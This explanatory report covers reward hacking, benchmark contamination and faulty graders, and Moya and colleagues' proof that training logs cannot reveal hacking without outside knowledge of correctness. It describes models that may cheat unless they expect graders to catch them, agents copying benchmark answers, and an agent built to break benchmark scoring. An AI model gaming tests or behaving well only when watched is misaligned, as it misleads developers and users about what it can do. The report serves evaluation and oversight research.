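These findings do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra is reward-seeking. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run of a much older model, before safety training, while Gray Swan tested finished products. Safety training may have reduced reward-seeking, or OpenAI may have fixed the environments that used to reward cheating. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend, although this would not easily explain why the effect grew between checkpoints.

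Gray Swan's low rates are evidence against a model being a reward-seeker that believes it can get away with cheating on ordinary tasks. They are much weaker evidence against it being a reward-seeker that expects to be caught. In either case, the low rates are useful to a company choosing an agent for work that resembles the scenarios. They are weaker evidence about work that nobody checks, where a model that behaves well only to satisfy a grader would have less reason to do so.

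Repeating the honesty experiment on a current model, before and after safety training, would help distinguish the explanations. If safety training had changed the model's goals, the difference between the two copies should shrink. If it had only taught the model that graders punish cheating, the copies should still behave differently once the documents changed that belief. But the method may become harder to use, because a more capable model might recognise that someone had implanted the belief and hide its usual behaviour.

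## Benchmark scores and the capability they stand for

A benchmark score is the share of a set of tasks on which a verifier accepted the model's work. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models, but both want to know how well the model will do on other work. Cheating and training on the answers make scores too high, and faulty tests can make them too low by rejecting correct work. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of coding agents, has had both faulty tests and leaked answers, so a score on it is now a poor guide to how many real bugs a model can fix. Benchmarks are more reliable for telling a much better model from a much worse one.

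### From a score to a capability

A model's capability at a kind of work is its success rate across all the tasks of that kind that people care about. For fixing bugs, those tasks include every programming language, public and private code, and both repairs that take ten minutes and repairs that take a week. Nobody can test all of them, so a benchmark takes a sample and scores the results with a verifier. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026) similarly describes an evaluation as giving a system tasks, checking its answers or actions, and producing a score.

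Treating a benchmark score as an estimate of capability means assuming that the tasks represent the whole range of that capability, the model hasn't seen the answers, the grader is sound, and nobody picked the published score from several. The first three assumptions have clearly failed in practice, and outsiders can rarely check the fourth.

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 196 of the tasks are fixes that take less than 15 minutes, and only 45 take more than an hour. A high score is good evidence that a model can make short repairs to public Python code, but much weaker evidence that it can do a month's work on a company's payroll system.

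Agents sometimes find the answers during the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 rollouts, and used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks. Many agents had taken shortcuts, such as finding the benchmark on Hugging Face and looking up the answer. A model can also have seen the answers in its training data, which researchers call contamination.

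An unsound grader can give an agent credit for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that *τ*-bench, which tests customer-service agents, counts empty responses as successes. The paper estimates that faults in tasks and grading can overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

Picking the best of several results inflates a score even if every run was conducted honestly. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 500 tasks. Its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and the best of ten runs will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Real scores usually vary less, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never. But developers can also choose among prompts, tools and agent programs, and these choices can affect the score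 more than chance does. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a significant rise in scores after the organisation upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

In early September 2026, published scores made Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 look better at agentic coding than GPT-6, with Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie (2026) doubts this ranking in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* and objects that developers often publish scores with very little detail about how they produced them. Without that detail, outsiders can't check whether Meta picked its best result, though the lack of detail doesn't show that it did.

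### Correcting a score for grader errors

If we know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, we can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. The observed rate has two parts, the correct responses that the grader accepts and the wrong ones that it also accepts:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

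true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / J

where J is again 1 minus both error rates.

Suppose a model scores 60% under a grader that accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 5% of correct ones. J is 0.95 − 0.20, or 0.75, so the true rate is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.75, or 53.3%, and the score overstates the model's ability. If the grader instead accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is still 0.75, but the true rate is (0.60 − 0.05)/0.75, or 73.3%, so the score understates the model's ability.

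If the error rates are the same for two models and J is positive, the better model still scores higher on average, but the gap between them appears smaller. With J at 0.75, a true gap of eight points appears as six. The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ between models, for instance because one exploits the tests and the other doesn't.

The formula assumes that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the response is correct, not on the task, the style of the answer or the model that wrote it. Real graders often violate this assumption. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with no reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing them became stronger, so error rates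 measured on one model may be useless for a stronger one.

The formula's false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that pass, is also easy to confuse with the share of passing responses that are wrong. Rajan measured the second share, finding that 6.9% of passing fixes were wrong. If 60% of a model's fixes pass and 6.9% of those are wrong, then 55.9% of all its fixes are correct and pass. The true share of correct fixes is higher if the tests also rejected some correct ones.

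### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench (2023) uses hidden tests to check that each bug is gone and that everything else still works. Some tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 problems it kept became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

Progress on the benchmark later slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found that at least 59.4% of these problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person.

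In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named get_annotation, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One mathematics task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three, because the programmers' original repair fixed all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

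The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had once estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If all 82 problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time. Flawed tests may therefore have contributed to the plateau as much as the models' limited ability did.

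OpenAI also found that models had information about the problems that the tasks didn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the task doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 wrote that the web framework Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, which it had apparently learned from Django's public release notes.

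OpenAI tested for contamination more broadly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem in at least some cases. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest examples for leaks. The test shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

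Overly strict tests and contamination make each other worse. If a test requires a specific name that the task description doesn't mention, a capable model that has never seen the project will fail, while a model that memorized the original fix will pass. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much models had seen of it during training, so it stopped reporting its own scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

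### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. Its publisher, Scale AI, reported that most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best two on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only 23.3% and 23.1%. Eight months later, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, rating 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks rated 249 (34.1%) as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the whole set, found that 15–24%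 of the tasks were unsolvable.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task earns only 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must also pass at least a third of the broken ones. It could do this legitimately by guessing what the tests require. It could also pass with incomplete work where the tests are too lax, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models might also have found or remembered the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

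So part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% may not reflect better programming, but the broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. Even if the model passed every one of them, it would have had to solve about 72% of the sound tasks to reach 80.3%.

OpenAI asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, instead of converting old repairs into tasks, but it didn't name a successor. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) offers some support for this advice. Ding's software looks for tests that depend on names or messages the task never states. It found such tests in at least a third of the tasks in benchmarks that took their task descriptions from release notes or language models' summaries, but in almost none where the designers had written or screened the tasks to match their tests.

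*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. This would have shown earlier how much of a score came from faulty tasks.

### Possible exploits and actual behaviour

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Hao Wang, reported that an agent had attacked the scoring of eight agent benchmarks and earned high scores without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports scores of 100% or nearly 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests computer use. The researchers blamed poor isolation between the agents and the systems that score them.

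The Berkeley audit shows that high scores on these benchmarks were possible without any of the skill they test. It doesn't show that any model on their leaderboards earned its score this way, because the researchers built their agent to cheat. The same caution applies to *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), in which three leading models searched for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks. The models found at least one way to cheat on 409 tasks (22%), but they had been told to look.

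Researchers have to read the records of ordinary runs to find out what models do by themselves. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) covers 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, most of them by Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers hand-labelled 53 runs on one benchmark, Frontier Science. The agent copied its answer from a source in 38 of them, derived it in 12, and answered from memory without using tools in the other three. Their automatic detector caught 29 of the 38 copied answers, so counts that rely on it alone will probably be too low.

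The 53 runs come from one benchmark, and the rate of cheating depends heavily on how easy a benchmark makes it to cheat. The rate also depends on the model, as the results from *SWE-Marathon* and Gray Swan show. Cheating inflates a score only if the grader misses it, and the *SWE-Marathon* verifier caught every bypass.

Basic precautions can remove some opportunities to look up the answer. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes each project's history after the bug report. An agent then can't find the human-written fix online or in the project's files, although it may still remember the fix from training.

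### Gains from random rewards

Scores can also rise during training for reasons unrelated to what the verifier rewards. The random rewards that Gupta and Joshi describe raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but gave Llama and OLMo2 models little or no benefit. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so Qwen can't have learned any mathematics from them.

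Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is a side effect of clipping, which limits how far an update can move each token's probability. Random rewards push a token's probability up about as often as down, but if the token is already likely, clipping limits only the downward pushes. For a token with a probability of 0.9, clipping stops a downward push at 0.72, which is 20% lower. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an upward push. Over repeated updates on the same rollouts, the model drifts towards whatever it already did most often, which raises accuracy if its usual method is better than its rarer ones.

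Another explanation is contamination. If Qwen saw MATH-500 problems during its earlier training, almost any further training on maths might make it recall the answers more reliably. The gain should then disappear on newly written problems.

The remaining explanation is that Qwen may already have been able to solve many of the problems before training, but scored lower because its answers were messy or it switched between methods. Training that only made its behaviour more consistent would then raise the score. If so, the untrained model should solve many of the same problems when given several attempts or a better prompt.

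More than one of these explanations may be true. Clipping can explain how a meaningless reward moves a model in a consistent direction, but it applies to every model family, so it cannot explain on its own why Qwen gained so much and Llama and OLMo2 did not. Contamination is the most worrying explanation for anyone who uses the benchmark, because it would make Qwen's score misleading both before and after training, whereas a strong start would mean only that the first score was too low.

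If the effects add up, correct rewards contributed about 7.7 of the 29.1 points, or roughly a quarter. A developer who saw only the 29.1-point gain would give the verifier too much credit. But RLVR can still teach a model something. With accurate rewards, the models that Egashira and colleagues trained improved greatly on newly generated sums, where recalling a benchmark could not help.

### Comparisons with real use

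Even a sound score on unseen tasks may not measure what users want. METR tested this by showing AI-written repairs to maintainers, the people who decide which proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) enter an open-source project. For its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

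The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure to adjust for the maintainers' strictness, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24.2 points lower on average than the models' scores from the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass those tests.

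Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A user who only wants the bug fixed may not mind the second kind, but a maintainer who has to look after the code for years will. The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems and doesn't interpret the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

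METR also looked for the opposite error by asking maintainers about 31 patches, covering 27 bugs, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one bug. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit because the two measured different things. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed and counted tests that would reject a correct repair, whether or not any model had written one. METR looked at patches that models had written, and most of those that failed were invalid.

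The study gives only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

A model can also write acceptable patches without saving anyone time, because someone has to explain the task and check the result. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though the leading models of the time could already solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

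METR (2026) also reports a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial finished their tasks about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many developers refused to take part because they might have had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore a poor guide to AI's current effect, but it still illustrates how far a benchmark score can be from a practical benefit.

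Benchmarks can miss harm as well as benefit. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents often took actions that would be disastrous in a real product, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. A customer might prefer an agent that scores slightly lower but avoids such actions.

### The case for benchmarks

METR says benchmarks can still help people compare models. Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, which is why organisations such as Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into a single index. If scores came mostly from quirks of individual tests, they would agree much less. The agreement is not conclusive, because several benchmarks can share a flaw, such as a reliance on public code.

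Rankings can also stay much the same when faults in a benchmark distort the scores. Ding examined 35 published runs on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 programming tasks, and found that 25 of the tasks had a test that depended on a name or path the agent couldn't reasonably infer. The parts of the software with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed the scores within projects but left the overall ranking much the same, because the hidden names had lowered nearly every agent's scores. The benchmark therefore understated what the agents could do.

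This reassurance applies less to models with similar scores. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) finds that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests, so a customer can learn almost nothing from a one-point lead there.

Hu argues that pass-or-fail grading hides real differences even when the tests are fair. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten models have different contest scores, but they all tie if they are graded only on whether they beat the median human, because a narrow win over that person counts the same as beating everyone. Hu recommends graded credit, which would let an old benchmark keep distinguishing models without a new set of harder tasks.

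New tests give better evidence because models have had less chance to see the answers. Today's agents still prove very capable on them, though results vary with the task. FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from Berkeley released in December 2026, removes the main contribution from the code of 48 published computer science papers, and an agent must write a better version. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. With only 48 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. The agents had five hours per task and no internet access. They may have seen the original code in training, but remembering it would not be enough because they had to beat it.

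Private code is another source of fresh tests. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks, such as billing and taxes, from production software that the company licensed from other businesses. Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, at 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so this figure could change a lot with a different sample and is weak evidence of general programming ability.

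The strongest evidence of real progress comes from problems with no known answer. When OpenAI's model proved open mathematical conjectures in October 2026, it could not have copied the proofs from its training data, because nobody had written them. That rules out contamination more firmly than any newly written benchmark can. But OpenAI released the successes without reporting how many attempts failed, so they show that the model can sometimes prove open conjectures, but not how often it would succeed on new ones.

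## Why detecting reward hacking needs auxiliary metrics

Moya and colleagues prove that even with a complete log of a training run, developers can't tell whether a rising reward comes from correct answers or from wrong answers that the verifier accepted, unless they have another source of knowledge about which responses are correct. People can supply that knowledge by checking responses, but they can only check a small sample. Auxiliary metrics are less accurate than human checks, but developers can run them on every rollout.

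### Observed but not optimised

Suppose the training software in the Fibonacci example also runs each program on n = 20 and logs whether it returns the right answer, 6,765. This fourth test is an auxiliary metric because developers record its result but still base the reward only on the original three tests. If the pass rate on the three rewarded tests rises from 40% to 90% while the pass rate on the fourth falls from 40% to 30%, the policy has learned something other than how to compute Fibonacci numbers.

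If developers add the fourth test to the reward, it is no longer an auxiliary metric. Training then rewards the policy for passing the test by any means, including writing programs that hard-code 6,765, so a high pass rate is weaker evidence that the programs are correct.

Developers usually benchmark finished models, but they can also run a benchmark at intervals during training and use the score as an auxiliary metric. The score shows how well the policy does on the benchmark's tasks, whereas a metric computed on the training rollouts shows what kind of behaviour the reward is reinforcing.

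An audit is a slower and more trustworthy check of a sample of responses, such as an engineer reading 50 accepted programs. Audit results can serve as an auxiliary metric as long as nobody trains on them.

A useful auxiliary metric provides information about the true objective that the reward does not. The average reward over the last 100 steps adds none, because it is computed only from the verifier's verdicts. The metric's errors should also differ from the verifier's. Suppose 2% of accepted responses are wrong, and a metric flags 80% of those but also 5% of the correct ones. About 25% of the flagged responses are then wrong, so a reviewer will find errors about 12 times as often by reading flagged responses as by sampling accepted responses at random. A metric that could not detect the errors the verifier misses would flag wrong and correct responses at the same rate, and only 2% of the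 flagged responses would be wrong.

Cost matters because a run can produce a million rollouts. A language-model judge that costs one cent per response would add $10,000.

Finally, the training process should not optimize for the metric. Putting the metric in the reward does this directly, but developers also do it when they keep the checkpoint with the best value or adjust the settings until the metric looks good. Choosing among ten checkpoints is much weaker selection than training on a million verdicts, but it still makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is.

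### Correct, hacked and rejected responses

Moya and colleagues use "hack" for any wrong response that the verifier accepts, including honest errors. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so every response is either correct, a hack, or wrong and rejected.

Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of all responses that are correct is then p(1 − q), and the share that are hacks is pq. If p is 60% and q is 30%, 42% of all responses are correct and 18% are hacks. The expected reward is p regardless of q.

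The analysis treats training as a smooth movement of the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, without random sampling. Under this idealisation p never falls, but q can move either way. Correct responses become rarer while the reward rises whenever

p × rate of change of q > (1 − q) × rate of change of p

In the example, suppose p rises by one point to 61%. The share of correct responses then rises from 42% to 42.1% if q also rises by one point, but falls to 41.5% if q rises by two.

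Whether q grows depends on how the three groups of responses are related inside the model. For each group, there is an average direction in which the parameters can move to make its responses more probable. Call these directions c for correct responses, h for hacks and r for rejected responses. Moya and colleagues prove that the hacked share grows exactly when

(h − c) · (c − r) + q × |h − c|² > 0

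The dot in the first term stands for a product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they broadly oppose each other. The paper calls this term leakage, and it is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also pushes the policy from correct responses towards hacks. For example, if correct programs tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and hacks are shorter still, a policy that learns to write shorter programs will drift towards hacks.

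The second term is hack bias. Hacks earn reward, so they pull the update in their own direction in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. This term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so hacking can lead to more hacking. The growth may stop because the directions change during training.

In the simplest case, one prompt has one response of each kind, and each response has its own parameter. The leakage is then −1 and |h − c|² is 2, so training favours whichever accepted response is already more common, and the hacked share grows if q is above one half.

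Moya and colleagues tested the condition on contextual bandits, tasks in which the policy makes one choice per prompt and is scored immediately. With 8 prompts and 48 possible responses to each, they could compute every probability exactly. In one set of runs, the leakage started at −1 and the hack bias at 4q. Correctness fell throughout when hacks initially made up half of the accepted responses, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and kept rising when they made up 10%.

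They then held the starting hacked share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness soon fell with one set of features but rose throughout with another. So even a developer who knew the exact share of hacks couldn't tell from that number alone whether hacking was about to grow.

### Two tasks with the same training record

The three Fibonacci tests also fit the triangular numbers, where the nth number is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both sequences have the values 0, 1 and 55 at n = 0, 1 and 10. Suppose a prompt asks for a function f(n) without saying what it should compute. One developer wants Fibonacci numbers and another wants triangular numbers, but both use the same three tests.

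If both developers start from the same model and use the same random seed, the first training step produces the same eight programs in both runs. The programs get the same verdicts, so the two policies get the same update, and every later step matches too. The two logs are therefore identical, even though each developer would count the other's correct programs as hacks.

Moya and colleagues prove the general version of this argument. Their training record includes all prompts, responses, verdicts, parameters and gradients, and anything that can be calculated from them. They draw three conclusions about a monitor that has only this record.

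A monitor that uses only the verifier's record of accepted and rejected responses can't detect reward hacking. A run in which every accepted response is correct can have the same record as a run in which some accepted responses are hacks, so the monitor will raise an alarm equally often for both. If it detects hacking 90% of the time, it also gives a false alarm in 90% of the clean runs with the same records.

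It also cannot reliably label individual responses, even with the information that some are hacks. Any label it gives a program that computes triangular numbers will be wrong for one of the two developers.

The record also isn't enough to guarantee a safe correction, because an update that makes hacks rarer for one developer makes correct programs rarer for the other. This also applies to the KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and its reference. If the KL divergence is 0.02, for instance, the probability of a hack is within ten percentage points of its value under the reference, but the penalty doesn't control whether that probability goes up or down.

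A bandit experiment with a different penalty, which discourages steep reward gradients, shows the problem. The researchers judged the same runs under two opposite definitions of correctness. With a weak penalty, hacks sometimes fell without a loss of correct responses under one definition, but never under the other. With a strong penalty, the other definition showed the benefit instead.

### What a monitor has to know

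These limits assume a fixed verifier, no false negatives and no outside knowledge of what is correct. Allowing false negatives doesn't help the monitor, because it only adds possibilities to rule out. Changing the verifier can help if the change brings in new knowledge. A test of f(5) would separate the two developers' tasks, since the fifth Fibonacci number is 5 and the fifth triangular number is 15, but someone has to know which answer to expect.

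The assumption about outside knowledge matters most, and it rarely holds completely. Real prompts usually describe what the function should do, and a person or language model that understands the word "Fibonacci" can read a program and see that it computes something else. The training record includes the program's text but not the knowledge needed to judge it. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor can succeed on a particular task, and that knowing the task's requirements can remove the ambiguity their proof relies on.

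The result shows that statistics such as reward, response length and KL divergence can't reveal hacking by themselves, but it doesn't rule out detecting hacking from logs combined with other assumptions. For example, a sudden jump in reward is evidence of hacking only if there is reason to think that honest learning is usually more gradual, and that belief may be wrong for a new model or task.

The limits of using a language model to review programs become more serious as tasks get harder to judge. A model can easily detect a program that returns 55 for almost every input. It may be unable to determine whether a 10,000-line program handles every case its users care about, and if it misses the same cases as the tests, its review adds little.

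### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit supplies the missing information by showing whether a particular accepted response is correct. If the first developer checks one triangular-number program and judges it wrong, the two tasks no longer have the same record.

Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training update. They compute the direction that would make the audited hacks more probable and move the parameters the opposite way. Because correct responses and hacks share parameters, this can make both rarer. A second version, projected audit correction, prevents this by removing the part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so any reduction in hacks from the correction is then matched by an equal increase in correct responses.

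The paper proves that hacks become rarer and correct responses more common if the audits cover all the hacks that the policy produces and the correction outweighs the pressure from the reward. If the correction also stays effective throughout training, the upper limit on the hacked share decays exponentially towards

D / (4λκ)

where D is an upper bound on the pressure towards hacks, λ is the strength of the correction and κ measures how effectively the correction acts on them.

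Auditing only a sample of accepted responses is sometimes enough. If the software audits a random quarter of them and gives each hack it finds four times the weight, the estimated direction of the policy update is right on average. A small batch of audits can still push the policy the wrong way.

In a bandit problem with a small neural network as the policy, the projected correction made hacks rarer and correct responses more common. The plain correction at first made both hacks and correct responses rarer. Without audits, hacks became more common.

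The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for its last pair, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected examples, then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses. The table gives average results on test prompts over five runs.

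| Training | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) | Hacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO alone | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Plain correction, all accepted responses audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Plain correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

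The acceptance rate ended at about 99% with or without audits, so it could not be used to tell which models had learned the task. With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all.

The projection helped the model learn faster. After five rounds, 85.0% of responses to a separate set of prompts were correct with the projected correction, compared with 65.6% with the plain one. By the end, though, the plain correction did at least as well. The correctness labels seem to matter much more than exactly how the update uses them.

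This setting was favourable for audits because the model had already learned the hack by imitation, more than half of the responses accepted at the start were hacks, and every audit was correct. If only 2% of accepted responses had been hacks, 72 random audits would have turned up one or two on average, and none about 23% of the time. Developers who train on audit results also need a fresh sample to check whether the correction worked.

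### How many audits to run

If a share s of accepted responses are hacks, the chance that n random audits catch at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^n

With s at 2%, 100 audits catch a hack with a probability of 87%, and it takes 149 to reach 95%.

| Share of accepted responses that are hacks | Chance that 100 audits catch at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
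| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one hack is roughly three divided by the share of hacks. By the same arithmetic, if 100 audits find no hacks, the share could still be nearly 3%.

The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every hack. An auditor who recognises 70% of them would need 213 audits instead of 149 when the share is 2%. Auditors also reject good work, as the maintainers in METR's study sometimes did, so a single rejection isn't proof of a hack.

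Catching one hack is much easier than noticing that hacking has increased. If hacks rose from 2% to 4% of accepted responses, developers would need to audit about 1,100 responses from before the rise and 1,100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At $50 per audit, that would cost $110,000.

A metric that is easy to compute makes it easier both to catch hacks and to notice when they become more common. Suppose a metric flags 80% of hacks and 5% of correct responses. If 2% of accepted responses are hacks, auditing 11 flagged responses gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the share of hacks doubles to 4%, the metric flags 8.0% of accepted responses instead of 6.5%, a change that would be clear from 10,000 rollouts at each point.

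But the flag rate could also rise because the policy has started writing correct programs in an unusual style. Developers can check for this by auditing flagged responses. They should also audit some unflagged responses, because the policy may have learned a hack that the metric never flags.

### Extra signals in economics

Employers face a similar problem when they can see a worker's results but not the worker's effort. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) shows that when an employer already pays by results, another signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the worker's actions that the results don't already contain. In one example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the employer can find out which part failed, the repairman can be paid more when that part was outside his control.

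In this model, even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. Employers can save money by checking only after bad results or by checking at random. Random checks are well suited to detecting reward hacking, but checking only after bad results would miss every hack, because hacks earn full reward.

Holmstrom's result depends on a mathematical shortcut called the first-order approach, which considers only small changes in the worker's behaviour. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a new condition that also covers large changes. Large changes are closer to reward hacking, where a policy may switch from solving a task to tampering with its tests.

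In Holmstrom's model, the worker chooses only how hard to work and can't work on the signal separately from the job. The employer uses the signal to set pay, so the result, taken literally, suggests putting every informative metric into the reward. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) instead lets the worker divide effort among several tasks. Paying teachers according to test scores may then draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The paper cites a South Carolina teacher who gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

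In their model, the incentive for one task should get weaker as competing tasks become harder to measure. A fixed wage can even be best, because people will do some work without extra pay. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent, because a policy learns nothing when every rollout gets the same reward. Developers therefore have to reward what they can measure, and they can use auxiliary metrics to check whether performance on the rest of the task is getting worse.

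Keeping a metric secret is another way to protect it. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests that academics would distort their work less if they didn't know which metrics would decide their promotion. Manheim also considers choosing the metric after people have acted. Both methods can seem unfair to the people being judged, and choosing afterwards also lets evaluators pick whichever metric suits them.

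Fairness is less of a concern with a policy in training, and a metric outside the reward is nearly secret by default, though a capable model may guess what developers check. Developers who store their rollouts can also write a new metric after the run is over, when training can no longer select against it. They should still decide in advance what would count as evidence of hacking. If they try ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will falsely flag a clean run.

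Using many metrics helps only if the same trick can't defeat them all. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of a school that tests more subjects, which doesn't stop students from cheating. Likewise, an agent that can alter the software running its tests can fake the results of both rewarded and unrewarded tests, so developers should run the unrewarded ones on a separate system that the agent can't reach.

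## Held-out tests, invariance tests and other auxiliary metrics in use

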